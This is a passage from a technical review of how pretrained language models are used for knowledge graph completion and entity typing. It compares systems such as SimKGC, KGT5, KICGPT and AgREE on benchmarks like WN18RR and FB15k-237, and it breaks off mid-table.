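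The system learns by contrast. For each true triple, training raises the similarity between the query and the correct tail relative to the similarities between the query and a set of wrong tails t′, called negatives. The loss to be minimised, known as InfoNCE, is

L = −log [ e^((φ(h,r,t) − γ)/τ) / ( e^((φ(h,r,t) − γ)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(φ(h,r,t′ᵢ)/τ) ) ]

The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when the correct tail scores far above all the negatives. The margin γ, set to 0.02, requires the correct tail to score slightly higher than it otherwise would need to. The temperature τ starts at 0.05 and controls how much the closest negatives count. At that value, a wrong tail with a similarity of 0.7 adds e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much to the sum as one with a similarity of 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on the wrong tails with the highest similarity.

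The negatives come from three places:

- In-batch negatives are the tails of the other triples in the same training batch. A batch of 1,024 triples supplies 1,023 of them at no extra cost, because the system has already computed their vectors.
- Pre-batch negatives are the tails from the two previous batches, another 2,048.
- The self-negative is the head entity of the query. Text-based systems tend to rank it highly because it shares so many words with the query.

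This makes 3,072 negatives, minus any that the graph lists as true. On the inductive version of Wikidata5M, where the test entities don't appear in the training graph, adding the single self-negative raised Hits@1 from 39.5% to 60.7%.

SimKGC's performance on WN18RR depended heavily on the training method. It reached an MRR of 0.644 with 255 in-batch negatives and 0.488 with five. With an older loss that weights all negatives equally, it reached 0.395 with 255 negatives and 0.380 with five. All four versions started from the same BERT weights and took the same definitions as input, so KG-BERT's low Hits@1 is poor evidence that BERT had stored little useful knowledge.

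### KGT5

In *Sequence-to-Sequence Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering*, Saxena, Kochsiek and Gemulla (2022) trained a network to write the missing entity's name. For example, given the text "predict tail: barack obama | born in", it should output "united states". Where two entities share a name, they added a short description or a number to tell them apart. The network learns to predict the name token by token and needs no negative examples.

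At test time the network generates 500 answers to each query, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A program matches the answers to entities and scores each entity by the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Entities missing from the samples rank last. Neither the computation nor the size of the network grows with the number of entities. KGT5 has 60 million parameters, while the embedding model ComplEx, which needs a separate vector for each of Wikidata5M's entities, has 614 million.

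KGT5 has the architecture of the smallest T5 but not its pretrained weights. It was trained from scratch on the graph alone, so it cannot have used any facts from web text. It nevertheless reached an MRR of 0.300 on Wikidata5M, close to ComplEx's 0.308, and a slightly higher Hits@1 (26.7% against 25.5%). It did better than ComplEx on queries with no known answer in the training graph (0.624 against 0.534) and worse on those with one to ten known answers (0.215 against 0.351). KGT5 also memorised poorly, with an MRR of 0.304 on the training triples, almost the same as on the test triples, while ComplEx scored 0.721 on the training triples.

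Part of KGT5's success comes from using the text of entity names, which an embedding model can't do. Saxena and colleagues noticed that many triples in another large graph, such as (Giovanni Bensi, family name, Bensi), needed only text processing to predict.

### Results on the three graphs

The table gives the MRR of each system. ComplEx and TuckER are embedding models like TransE and RotatE but use different scoring formulas. The figures come from Wang et al. and Saxena et al.

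| System | Text it reads | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | Wikidata5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | none | 0.243 | 0.279 | 0.253 |
| RotatE | none | 0.476 | 0.338 | 0.290 |
| ComplEx | none | 0.475 | 0.348 | 0.308 |
| TuckER | none | 0.470 | 0.358 | – |
| KG-BERT | definitions | 0.216 | – | – |
| KGT5, not pretrained | names, some definitions | 0.508 | 0.276 | 0.300 |
| SimKGC | names and descriptions | 0.666 | 0.336 | 0.358 |

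SimKGC's MRR was 0.19 higher than that of the best embedding model in the table on WN18RR and 0.05 higher on Wikidata5M, but 0.02 lower than TuckER's on FB15k-237. KG-BERT has no published MRR on FB15k-237, but its Hits@10 there was 42.0%, compared with 53.3% for RotatE.

Differences between the graphs explain this pattern better than facts stored in the language model do. FB15k-237 covers films, places and famous people, which are common topics in BERT's training text, yet it is the only graph on which SimKGC had no advantage. Its entities have about 37 links on average, which gives an embedding model plenty of structure to learn from, while those in WN18RR have about four. WN18RR also consists of dictionary entries, and a definition usually begins by naming a broader term, which is often the answer. For example, Saxena and colleagues point out that WordNet defines Hylidae as "the amphibian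 family of tree frogs", and its hypernym is "amphibian family". WordNet's text is freely available online, so a pretrained model may also have memorised some of it. Wang and colleagues add that many links in FB15k-237 cannot be predicted from the available information.

Embedding models are no longer the strongest systems that work from structure alone. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prefixes*, list the graph-only network AdaProp at 0.562 on WN18RR, below SimKGC, and at 0.417 on FB15k-237, far above it. Their own system feeds a summary of the surrounding graph into the upper layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters and scores 0.621 and 0.488. Although this language model is much larger than SimKGC's, the system does not beat SimKGC on WN18RR, but it does considerably better on FB15k-237.

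### Separating the weights from the descriptions

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training Transformers for Knowledge Graph Completion*, measured how much the pretrained weights and the descriptions each contribute to performance on Wikidata5M. Their system, iHT, also encodes queries and candidates separately. The table shows the MRR on development data.

| Version of iHT | Entities seen in training | New entities |
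|---|---|---|
| BERT weights, descriptions | 0.346 | 0.612 |
| Random weights, descriptions | 0.333 | 0.525 |
| BERT weights, names only | 0.290 | 0.250 |

(Scores for new entities are higher because the system ranks fewer than 7,500 candidates instead of 4.6 million.)

For entities in the training graph, starting from BERT's weights raised the score by 0.013, and including descriptions raised it by 0.056. With 20 million triples to learn from, a network with random initial weights did nearly as well as one that started from BERT. BERT's weights helped more with new entities, but descriptions still helped four times as much as the weights did. If BERT had stored most of these facts and could retrieve them, a name should have been enough. However, descriptions also distinguish between people who share a name, so the lower score without them isn't due only to missing facts. Chen and colleagues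 don't report results for names only with random weights, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.250 comes from stored facts and how much from clues in the names.

The gain of 0.087 from BERT's weights on new entities may come from facts BERT has stored about these entities, or simply from BERT being better than an untrained network at reading their descriptions. In *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?*, Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations by changing the text while keeping the graph's structure the same.

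| Version of the data | Entity names | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | real | real |
| Virtual World | swapped among entities | real, but with the swapped names inserted |
| Anonymized Entities | random strings | real, but with the random strings inserted |
| Inconsistent Descriptions | real or swapped | real text that no longer fits the entity's place in the graph |
| Fully Anonymized | real or random strings | random strings |

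In the Virtual World version, every mention of Turing might become "Basel", in the triples and in the descriptions. What a model has stored about the real Basel is now useless, but the descriptions still support the triples. An embedding model would get exactly the same score as before. The researchers tested SimKGC, KGT5 and two other systems, once with pretrained weights and once with random ones, and measured Hits@10. (Unlike Saxena and colleagues, they also ran KGT5 with pretrained weights.)

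Pretrained weights helped every system on the original data. On Wikidata5M, where only SimKGC would run, the advantage was clear only when both names and descriptions were unchanged, which is good evidence that SimKGC used stored facts about real entities. On the other two graphs, pretraining often still helped after the names had changed. Sakai and colleagues attributed this to an ability to read, because the benefit disappeared when the descriptions were also made useless. In that case, the systems with random weights did at least as well as the pretrained ones, and the language models did no better than TransE.

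On WN18RR with altered names, KGT5 with pretrained weights hardly learned at all, however long it trained, while KGT5 with random weights learned reasonably well. The pretrained model's existing associations with the names seem to have interfered with learning the new facts. A drop in score after a name swap may therefore overstate how much the system relied on stored facts before the swap.

Sakai and colleagues also counted how often the description of the entity in a test query contains the answer. This was the case for 15.3% of test triples in WN18RR, 4.5% in FB15k-237 and 4.6% in Wikidata5M. A system could solve these by copying the answer from the description. The count excludes descriptions that only imply the answer, so text probably helps in many more cases.

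Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022) give better evidence for stored facts in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Knowledge Graph Completion?*. Their system, PKGC, turns a triple into a sentence, such as "LeBron James plays for Lakers", optionally adds a definition of each entity, and fine-tunes a language model to judge the result. For every test triple, they counted the sentences in Wikipedia that mention both entities. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so the count roughly measures how often BERT had seen the fact. PKGC judged triples more accurately as the count rose. The accuracy of two embedding models stayed flat or fell slightly, so the triples with higher counts were not simply easier. PKGC still beat both embedding models when no sentence mentioned the two entities together, so its advantage on those triples must come from something other than a memorised sentence.

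Stored facts should matter most when the graph provides little training data, and some results suggest that they do. PKGC lost little accuracy when trained on less data, while the embedding models lost a lot. Kocijan and Lukasiewicz found the same tendency with small networks pretrained on 30 million triples extracted from Wikipedia. This pretraining raised the MRR by about 0.06 over the best earlier system on a graph with 15,500 training triples, but brought only small gains on WN18RR and FB15k-237. Results got worse when they pretrained the networks to predict the next word of Wikipedia.

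The knowledge such networks learn is not very consistent, either. Kocijan and colleagues later found that networks trained on extracted triples often changed their answers when a synonym replaced a name or when the query stated the relation in reverse.

### True answers that the graph doesn't list

Filtered ranking removes correct answers that the graph lists, but not those missing from it, which a completion system is meant to find. Lv and colleagues argue that this is particularly unfair to language models, because they bring in facts from outside the graph. When asked what England contains, one model ranked Lancashire, Suffolk and Sunderland at the top. All three are correct, but the evaluation script counted only Pontefract, in fourteenth place, because the dataset contained no triples for the others.

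Scoring usually assumes a closed world, in which any triple not in the dataset is false. Under an open-world assumption, such triples are unknown, so somebody has to check them. Lv and colleagues took 200 test triples from each of two datasets, a new one called Wiki27K and a cleaned version of FB15k-237, and filled in each system's first choice. Three students judged whether the completed triples were true, without knowing which system had produced them. The table compares Hits@1 with the share that the students accepted, both in per cent.

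| System | Wiki27K, Hits@1 | Wiki27K, checked | FB15k-237 (cleaned), Hits@1 | FB15k-237 (cleaned), checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 12.3 | 30.5 | 17.7 | 53.0 |
| TuckER | 18.3 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 51.0 |
| KG-BERT | 11.9 | 35.5 | 13.9 | 47.5 |
| PKGC, names only | 18.9 | 44.0 | 23.2 | 58.5 |
| PKGC with definitions | 23.0 | 47.5 | 26.1 | 62.5 |

Human checking nearly doubled or more than doubled the absolute score of every system in the table, so the standard figures greatly underestimate how often a first choice is true.

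The effect on the comparison between language models and embedding models is smaller. On Wiki27K, KG-BERT gained 24 points and TuckER 15, which put KG-BERT 2.5 points ahead. That lead is well within the margin of error, which is about 7 points either way with 200 triples. On the cleaned FB15k-237, RotatE gained 35 points, slightly more than KG-BERT, and KG-BERT stayed behind both embedding models. The clearest change is in PKGC's lead over TuckER on Wiki27K, which grew from less than 1 point to 11 with no definitions in PKGC's input. This is some of the best evidence that a completion system can draw on knowledge in a language model's weights, although PKGC also relied on TuckER. To save time, the language models only reordered a shortlist produced by TuckER, which contained 30 candidates for PKGC.

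Wang and colleagues also had people check some of SimKGC's first choices on Wikidata5M that the script had marked wrong. These reviewers judged 49% correct, 34% wrong and 17% impossible to decide. If 49% of all the first choices marked wrong were correct, SimKGC's Hits@1 would rise from 31% to about 65%. The researchers didn't check any embedding model's errors, so these results don't show whether SimKGC's lead over those models would change.

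When the tail was missing, 24% of the supposed errors were correct, compared with 74% when the head was missing. For the query (?, place of birth, St. Louis), SimKGC answered with the boxer William Douglas Guthrie, who was born there. The dataset expected a different person, but any of the thousands of people born in St. Louis would have been correct. Such an answer is useful for filling gaps in a graph, but it takes much less knowledge than saying where a particular person was born. SimKGC could also have taken the answer from Guthrie's description, which names St. Louis as his birthplace.

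Unlisted facts distort results much less when a system only has to judge whether a given triple is true. Lv and colleagues found that about 5% of the triples labelled false in this task were actually true, compared with over 30% of the first choices counted as errors under Hits@1. With checked labels, PKGC with definitions judged 84.4% of triples correctly on the cleaned FB15k-237, and TuckER 71.0%. However, most of the false triples in that test were easy to reject. When the researchers replaced them with the wrong answers that TransE ranked as most plausible, accuracy fell to 66.9% for PKGC and 55.4% for TuckER, compared with 50% for guessing. A curator who uses a language model to check another completion system's suggestions would face triples more like these.

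## Knowledge graph completion with prompted large language models

KG-BERT, SimKGC and KGT5 need training on the graph they are meant to complete. A chat model such as GPT-3.5 learned from far more text than BERT and follows instructions without further training, so it might fill gaps in any graph from memory. But it cannot easily rank every entity in the graph, which link prediction requires.

Listing Wikidata5M's 4.6 million entities in a prompt would take about 14 million tokens per query, assuming three tokens per name, and asking about each candidate separately would take 4.6 million calls. An open question needs no list, but the model may answer with something that isn't in the graph, or use a different name for something that is. *Filter-then-Generate* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) reports that large language models consistently did worse than conventional completion methods, even with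 elaborate prompts or special fine-tuning, and attributes this partly to the number of candidates and the models' invented answers.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *KICGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 with open questions on the full test sets of two knowledge graphs. On FB15k-237, it answered 23.7% correctly without an example and 26.7% with one, while the embedding model RotatE has a Hits@1 of 24.1%. This is a good result for a model not trained on the graph and suggests that GPT-3.5 had stored many of the facts, although it may have seen Freebase itself in pretraining. On WN18RR, it answered only 21.2% correctly with an example, about half of RotatE's 42.8%.

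Researchers have found three ways around the ranking problem. They have the language model reorder a shortlist from another system, give it information about the graph as vectors, or have it write an answer that a program then links to an entity.

### Reranking a shortlist

KICGPT, the system built by Wei and colleagues, combines RotatE with GPT-3.5. RotatE ranks all the entities, and GPT-3.5 reorders only the top m, where m is between 10 and 50. If RotatE's ranking is e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, the final ranking is

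e′₁, …, e′ₘ, eₘ₊₁, eₘ₊₂, …

where e′₁ to e′ₘ are the same m entities in a new order. The prompt also contains as many triples from the graph as will fit. Some have the same relation as the query and serve as analogies, and others mention the query's entity and serve as background.

One example query asks what type of union the comic actor Stan Laurel had. The shortlist, in order, is marriage, domestic partnership, civil union, official website, the film *Rang De Basanti*, HBO, male, television, Judaism and the Crusades. The prompt gives "marriage" as the answer for the voice actor Mel Blanc, and adds that Laurel won the Screen Actors Guild Life Achievement Award. GPT-3.5 left marriage in first place and moved *Rang De Basanti* from fifth to eighth. Answering this query takes almost no knowledge of Laurel, since only three candidates are types of union and the prompt includes the same answer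 for Blanc.

If RotatE had ranked marriage eleventh, it would not have been included in the prompt to GPT-3.5. It would have stayed eleventh in the final ranking, regardless of how much information GPT-3.5 had about Laurel's life.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information*, measured how often a shortlist misses the answer. They took 20 candidates per query on FB15k-237 from the graph-only network AdaProp. The candidates included a correct answer for 79.72% of 22,850 queries, so even a perfect reranker would fail on about a fifth of them. Their own system, based on Llama-3.1-8B, ranked a correct answer first for 36.7% of all queries, which is less than half of those with a correct answer among the candidates. The evaluation seems to accept any correct answer to a query, which makes it easier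 than the standard one, so the system's MRR of 0.502 may not be the record it appears to be.

One remedy is to let the language model add its own candidates. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes KGR3, a system that merges these with an embedding model's candidates before reranking them.

### What the language model adds to the shortlist

KICGPT raised the MRR on FB15k-237 from RotatE's 0.338 to 0.412. Wei and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the knowledge inside GPT-3.5, but their own experiments suggest that it comes from the triples in the prompt.

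| Version | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE alone | 0.338 | 24.1% | 53.3% |
| Reranked, no triples in the prompt | 0.342 | 24.1% | 48.1% |
| Reranked, random triples | 0.349 | 27.1% | 48.1% |
| Reranked, relevant triples in random order | 0.368 | 28.3% | 49.7% |
| Reranked, relevant triples in a chosen order (KICGPT) | 0.412 | 32.7% | 55.4% |

Without triples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 put the right answer first exactly as often as RotatE did, and it pushed some right answers out of the top ten. Most of the gain came from adding relevant triples in a good order. The order probably matters because it determines which triples fit into the prompt.

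GPT-3.5's stored facts may still have been useful, because the triples also help it interpret the query. In the Laurel example, the relation has a barely readable name that begins "type_of_union of marriage of people". Even random triples raised Hits@1 by three points, perhaps because they showed GPT-3.5 how the task works. But its own knowledge wasn't enough to improve on RotatE.

Newer models do better than earlier ones without help from the graph. *Athena* (2026) treats the task of finding which software libraries a vulnerability affects as graph completion. Its graph model alone had an average F-score of 0.470. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 reranked the same candidates without fine-tuning or graph embeddings and scored between 0.548 and 0.561. A smaller model with both fine-tuning and graph embeddings scored 0.602. *Athena* concludes that both are necessary,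 but the four larger models had neither, so this comparison can't show which one mattered. It also can't separate what the models had stored about the libraries from their skill at reading the query.

*GS-Quant* (2026), which describes each entity's place in the graph with short codes, found little benefit from using a larger language model. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the 14-billion-parameter version raised the MRR from 0.439 to 0.451 on FB15k-237 and from 0.625 to 0.629 on WN18RR. Because larger models store more facts, this suggests that stored facts are not very important to fine-tuned rerankers. Graph information had a larger effect in *DrKGC* (2025). When its language model chose among the candidates without graph embeddings, scores fell by 2% to 14%, depending on the dataset and the measure.

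### Feeding graph embeddings into the model

Triples written out as text take up a lot of space in the prompt and cover only a small part of the graph. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Perform Better in Knowledge Graph Completion*, supplied the graph as vectors instead. Their system, KoPA, works in four steps:

1. An embedding model supplies the vectors for entities and relations.
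2. A small network, called an adapter, converts the vectors of a triple into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words.
3. The converted vectors go at the start of the prompt, like a few extra words. The language model reads from left to right, so it can use them when it processes everything that follows.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the language model to answer "true" or "false" when given a triple.

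KoPA therefore judges single triples and doesn't rank entities. It also goes beyond prompting, because it needs training on the graph.

Liu and colleagues, whose *Beyond Prefixes* dates from October 2025, argue that a prefix of this kind connects the graph with the text only superficially. Their system, GMT, summarises the relations around the query's entities in 32 vectors, together called M. Each of the top eight layers of Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, then performs an extra step for every token:

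h ← h + g · CrossAttn(h, M)

Here h is the token's current vector. Cross-attention compares h with the 32 vectors and returns a mixture of the most relevant ones. The weight g starts at zero, so at first the model behaves as if nothing had been added. Training adjusts g and the other new parts but leaves Alpaca's original weights unchanged.

GMT still depends on a shortlist, because it reranks 20 candidates from AdaProp.

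| Version | FB15k-237, MRR | WN18RR, MRR |
|---|---|---|
| AdaProp alone | 0.417 | 0.562 |
| GMT with a prefix in place of cross-attention | 0.425 | 0.558 |
| GMT | 0.488 | 0.621 |

A language model of 7 billion parameters, used with a prefix, hardly changed AdaProp's ranking despite the facts it had stored. The improvement came from giving the model better access to the graph. Liu and colleagues report no version without graph information, so Alpaca's own contribution remains unknown.

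GMT also uses a second language model, GPT-4o, to write definitions of the relations, which it compares to select which neighbouring relations to summarise. Using the bare relation names instead lowered the MRR on FB15k-237 to 0.454. Definitions from the much smaller Llama-3-8B gave 0.478, so writing them doesn't require a particularly knowledgeable model.

### Writing an answer and linking it to an entity

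A model that writes its answer doesn't need a shortlist, so it isn't limited to the candidates on one. *GenIC* (Gader and Algergawy, 2025) fine-tunes 0.64% of the parameters of T5, which receives the head entity's name, types and description along with the relation. Beam search then builds several answers in parallel, token by token, and keeps the most probable ones.

The results varied greatly between graphs. On CoDEx, a dataset drawn from Wikidata, GenIC had a Hits@1 of 43.4%, against 25.7% for RotatE. It scored lower than RotatE on FB15k-237 (14.2% against 24.0%) and WN18RR (27.7% against 42.7%). Gader and Algergawy suggest that T5 is more familiar with the encyclopedic facts in CoDEx. But on that dataset they also gave the model people's occupations as types, and they didn't test a network with random weights, so the advantage may come from the input.

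Baci, Friedrichs and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Chain of Thoughts Prompts for Predicting Entities, Relations, and Even Literals*, use a program to search for the best prompt with fewer than 30 training examples, without changing the model's weights. Their method can also predict numbers, which methods that only rank entities can't. However, they tested it only on small graphs, because prompt length limits the size of the graph it can handle.

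### Judging a given triple

Triple verification, also called triple classification, avoids the ranking problem because the model only has to classify one triple as true or false. The table shows the accuracy that Liu and colleagues reported, in per cent. UMLS is a medical dataset, CoDEx-S comes from Wikidata and FB15k-237N from Freebase. Half the test triples are false, so guessing would score 50.

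| System | UMLS | CoDEx-S | FB15k-237N |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 92.1 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Alpaca, prompted | 52.6 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 67.6 | 54.7 | 60.2 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned on triples as text | 86.0 | 80.3 | 69.9 |
| KoPA | 92.6 | 82.7 | 77.7 |
| GMT | 94.6 | 89.0 | 84.1 |

Of the two prompted models, Alpaca accepted too many triples and GPT-3.5 far too few. Alpaca accepted 99.8% of the true triples in CoDEx-S, but only because it accepted nearly every triple. On FB15k-237N, GPT-3.5 accepted 24% of the true triples and about 4% of the false ones, a figure calculated from its precision. The triples it accepted were therefore more likely to be true than those it rejected, but a curator who kept only the accepted ones would have discarded three quarters of the true facts. Both models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

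Fine-tuning Alpaca on triples written as text raised its accuracy by 14 to 33 points, and adding KoPA's graph embeddings raised it by a further 2 to 8. *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy depended on the graph. Its system combines a language model with graph embeddings and logical rules from an ontology, and removing both the embeddings and the rules lowered accuracy by about 23% to 24%.

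In *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, Cui (2026) tried adding text instead of graph information. In this system, GenVer, a small network trained on Wikipedia sentences generates a sentence expressing the triple, and BERT then evaluates the two together. Cui tested GenVer on four datasets made from the older Freebase set, with false triples created by random substitution.

| System | 2 relations | 4 relations | 8 relations | 16 relations |
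|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding model | 88.73 | 89.68 | 87.20 | 89.83 |
| BERT with the triple only | 85.33 | 88.84 | 88.53 | 88.06 |
| GenVer | 91.52 | 90.67 | 88.56 | 90.51 |

The added sentence improved BERT's accuracy by 6 points on the first dataset but by only 0.03 on the third. Cui doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs, so the smaller margins may be due to chance.

Cui also warns that the generated sentences are "not independent evidence" that a triple is true. The generator's only input is the triple, so anything it adds comes from its weights or is made up. For a false triple linking the film *The Grudge* with a release in Buenos Aires, it produced text about a song "by Buenos Aires and Bryan Adams", and BERT scored the triple 0.9998 out of 1. For a true triple about MC Hammer's Grammy nomination, the generated sentence said that Hammer had won Album of the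 Year. BERT classified that triple correctly, but a curator who relied on the sentence as evidence would have been misinformed about the award.

### Entities newer than the model

A language model can't have stored facts about entities that didn't exist when its training data was collected. In *AgREE*, Zhao, Conia and colleagues (2025) tested completion on such entities. Their test queries were 3,664 triples about 332 Wikidata entities with a starting date between January and May 2025, including television series, hotels and the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

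The AgREE system uses DeepSeek-V3, whose training data ended in July 2024. It receives the query with a description of the entity and example triples, and answers directly if it is confident. Otherwise it searches Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google, and decides after each search whether it has found enough information. It then writes at least ten answers in order of confidence, and a program links them to entities.

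The table gives Hits@1 for queries with a missing tail. (SimKGC scores higher on Wikidata5M here than in the previous section because missing heads are much harder to predict.)

| System | Searches for text | Wikidata5M | New entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGT5 with neighbouring triples and descriptions | no | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| SimKGC | no | 59.7% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with a standard search procedure (ReAct) | Wikipedia | – | 30.2% |
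| AgREE | Wikipedia and Google | 67.2% | 45.2% |

The two systems without search did almost as well as AgREE on established entities and very badly on new ones. SimKGC's 14.8% on the new entities can't come from stored facts about them, since its underlying model, BERT, is years older than they are. But SimKGC takes descriptions as input, and some answers are easy to infer from them. One new entity, the Hampton by Hilton Potsdam Babelsberg, is described as a hotel in Potsdam, and the systems had to predict its country and owner. KGT5's score of exactly zero is therefore suspicious. A model that knows nothing about these entities should still sometimes guess "Germany", so something in the setup may have gone wrong.

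Zhao and colleagues don't report how DeepSeek-V3 does on the new entities without search, which would have been the most direct test of completion from memory. The closest evidence is how often AgREE answered without searching. It did so for only 12% of the queries about new entities, but for 4,377 queries on Wikidata5M, which is 59% or 85% of the test set, depending on which of the two sizes given in the paper is right. AgREE therefore seems to have relied heavily on DeepSeek-V3's memory for established entities and to have searched in most of the cases where that memory wasn't enough. A few of the new entities may still have been in DeepSeek-V3's training data, because a series first shown in January 2025 could have been announced before July 2024.

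A completion system therefore needs text to read about new entities, either from a search or a description. Old entities can also lead to errors if the model is wrongly confident about them. When asked for the occupation of one Barbara Johnson, AgREE didn't search and listed ten occupations, including literary critic, translator and philosopher, but the answer in the dataset was journalist.

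## Entity typing with masked and generative language models

Entity typing tests whether a language model knows what kind of thing an entity is. This is more basic than knowing other facts about the entity, since a model can correctly classify a hotel but fail to name its owner. The task has two forms. In a knowledge graph, the system receives an entity, usually with some of its triples, and predicts types that the graph lacks. *A Semantic Partitioning Method for Large-Scale Training of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2025) treats this as a branch of graph completion in which one entity can have several correct types. Turing, for example, was a mathematician, a computer scientist and a person.

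The other form starts from a sentence with a marked word or phrase, called the mention, and the correct types depend on the sentence. *Prompt-Learning for Fine-Grained Entity Typing* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "London is the fifth album by the rock band Jesus Jones", where London belongs under music.

Typing a mention therefore draws on both stored knowledge and clues in the sentence. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Barack Obama attended Biden's presidential inauguration", where the types "democrat" and "ex-president" require knowledge about Obama because the sentence supports neither. *Ultra-Fine Entity Typing with Weak Supervision from a Masked Language Model* (Dai, Song and Wang, 2021) gives the opposite case, a sentence about meeting the film star Leonardo DiCaprio on a flight. Here "passenger" comes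 entirely from the sentence, while "actor" could come from the sentence or the model's weights.

Stored knowledge can also lead to mistakes. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) examines a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to find and classify names in text. In 38.2% of its errors, the model assigned the wrong type. It labelled "Permian" a location, apparently because of an association learned in pretraining, although the dataset's guidelines required a different type.

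### Filling in the type as a missing word

Ding and colleagues turned typing into BERT's pretraining task. To type New York in "He is from New York", they add the template "In this sentence, New York is a ___", and BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. A verbalizer, which is a list of words for each type, converts these probabilities into scores for the types. For the type Location/City, it contains "location" and "city", and can also include related nouns such as "metropolis" and "town". If type y has m words, its score is

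P(y | x) = (1/m) Σⱼ λⱼ P(blank = wⱼ | x)

where x is the sentence with the template and λⱼ is the weight given to word wⱼ.

Ordinary fine-tuning instead adds a new layer that converts BERT's vector for the sentence directly into a probability for each type. With 66 types and vectors of 768 numbers, this layer has 66 × 768 + 66 = 50,754 weights, which start out random. Huang, Meng and Han (2022), in *Few-Shot Fine-Grained Entity Typing with Automatic Label Interpretation and Instance Generation*, point out that a model with so many new weights easily overfits to a handful of examples. Prompting with a fixed template adds no new weights, because it reuses BERT's trained layer for predicting words.

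Ding and colleagues trained BERT both ways on the same labelled examples. The table shows strict accuracy (%) on three datasets, which have 66, 86 and 46 types. "FT" is ordinary fine-tuning.

| Examples per type | Few-NERD, FT | Few-NERD, prompt | OntoNotes, FT | OntoNotes, prompt | BBN, FT | BBN, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 17.6 | – | 25.1 | – | 55.8 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 43.9 | 3.7 | 39.0 | 0.8 | 40.7 |
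| 4 | 33.1 | 57.0 | 11.2 | 38.4 | 19.3 | 52.2 |
| 16 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 39.7 | 55.0 |
| Full training set | 79.8 | 79.9 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 65.9 |

With one example per type, prompting was 35 to 40 points ahead of fine-tuning. On Few-NERD, that is only 66 examples for a test set of almost 97,000 mentions, so most of the knowledge BERT needed must already have been in its weights. The fine-tuned version started from the same weights, so the gap doesn't mean that it lacked this knowledge. Its new layer represents "city" only as an output number and has to learn from examples which vectors belong to it, while the prompted version gets the meaning of each type from its name. About 1,000 examples were enough to close the gap on Few-NERD.

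The scores with no examples are more direct evidence of existing knowledge. Prompting scored 17.6%, while guessing at random among 66 types would score about 1.5%. On BBN, BERT did better with no examples than with any number from one to 16, so training on a very small set may have damaged an ability it already had. Some of BBN's training labels are also wrong, which makes results from small samples erratic.

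Some of BERT's knowledge was hard to extract through the verbalizer. Without examples, BERT almost never chose the right label for sports leagues or attacks, because the words for these types are rare. Ding and colleagues then trained it on pairs of Wikipedia sentences without type labels. Training made BERT's predictions for the blank more similar if both sentences mentioned the same entity, and less similar if they mentioned different ones. Accuracy on Few-NERD rose from 17.6% to 24.0%, and BERT began to identify leagues and attacks. The training still involved some supervision, because a dictionary of entities and their types helped select the pairs that mentioned different entities.

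Huang and colleagues tested another model, RoBERTa, and found a similar advantage for prompting in results averaged over five random samples of examples. With five examples per type, fine-tuning reached 36.1% on Few-NERD, compared with 56.9% for Ding and colleagues' method. With the full training sets, fine-tuning scored 1 to 2 points higher than a simple prompt on all three datasets.

They also improved the verbalizer. Related words do little to identify a label such as "GPE", which covers countries, states and cities, or to distinguish a sports team from a sports league. Their system learns from the examples how strongly each word in the vocabulary indicates each type. Training also makes the word lists of neighbouring types, such as team and league, less alike. These changes and a method for generating extra examples raised accuracy to 59.7%.

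### BERT's guesses as training labels

*Ultra-Fine Entity Typing* (2018) introduced a much harder dataset, with 9 general types such as "person", 121 fine types and 10,201 ultra-fine types. People labelled about 6,000 examples, with an average of five types each. Only a third of these examples are for training, and the whole set uses only 2,300 of the ultra-fine types, so most types appear rarely or never in the training examples.

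Earlier systems added millions of automatic labels, taken from knowledge bases or from the main noun of a phrase, such as "actor" in "a famous actor". These sources supply fewer than two types per example, and knowledge bases omit types that depend on context, such as "passenger" for DiCaprio.

Dai and colleagues obtained more labels from BERT. They inserted a Hearst pattern, a phrase that links a class to its members, to get "In late 2015, ___ such as Leonardo DiCaprio starred in The Revenant". BERT's five most probable words for the blank were "actors", "stars", "actor", "directors" and "filmmakers". A program changed plurals to singulars, removed words that weren't in the dataset's list of types, and kept the ten most probable.

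These guesses would have been poor final answers. The best single pattern, "and any other ___" after the mention, gave an F-score of 25.3% on development data, and choosing among three patterns for each mention gave 27.9%. The blank holds only one word, so BERT couldn't produce types such as "football player". It could also attach the pattern to the wrong noun and so label "the factory in Thailand" as a country.

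But the guesses were useful for training. Dai and colleagues first trained a typing model on the automatic labels and then fine-tuned it on the human ones. Finally, in a step called self-training, they used this model to relabel the automatically labelled data and trained a new version on its confident labels. The scores below are percentages on the test set.

| Training labels | Precision | Recall | F-score |
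|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 51.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| With existing automatic labels | 50.8 | 39.7 | 44.6 |
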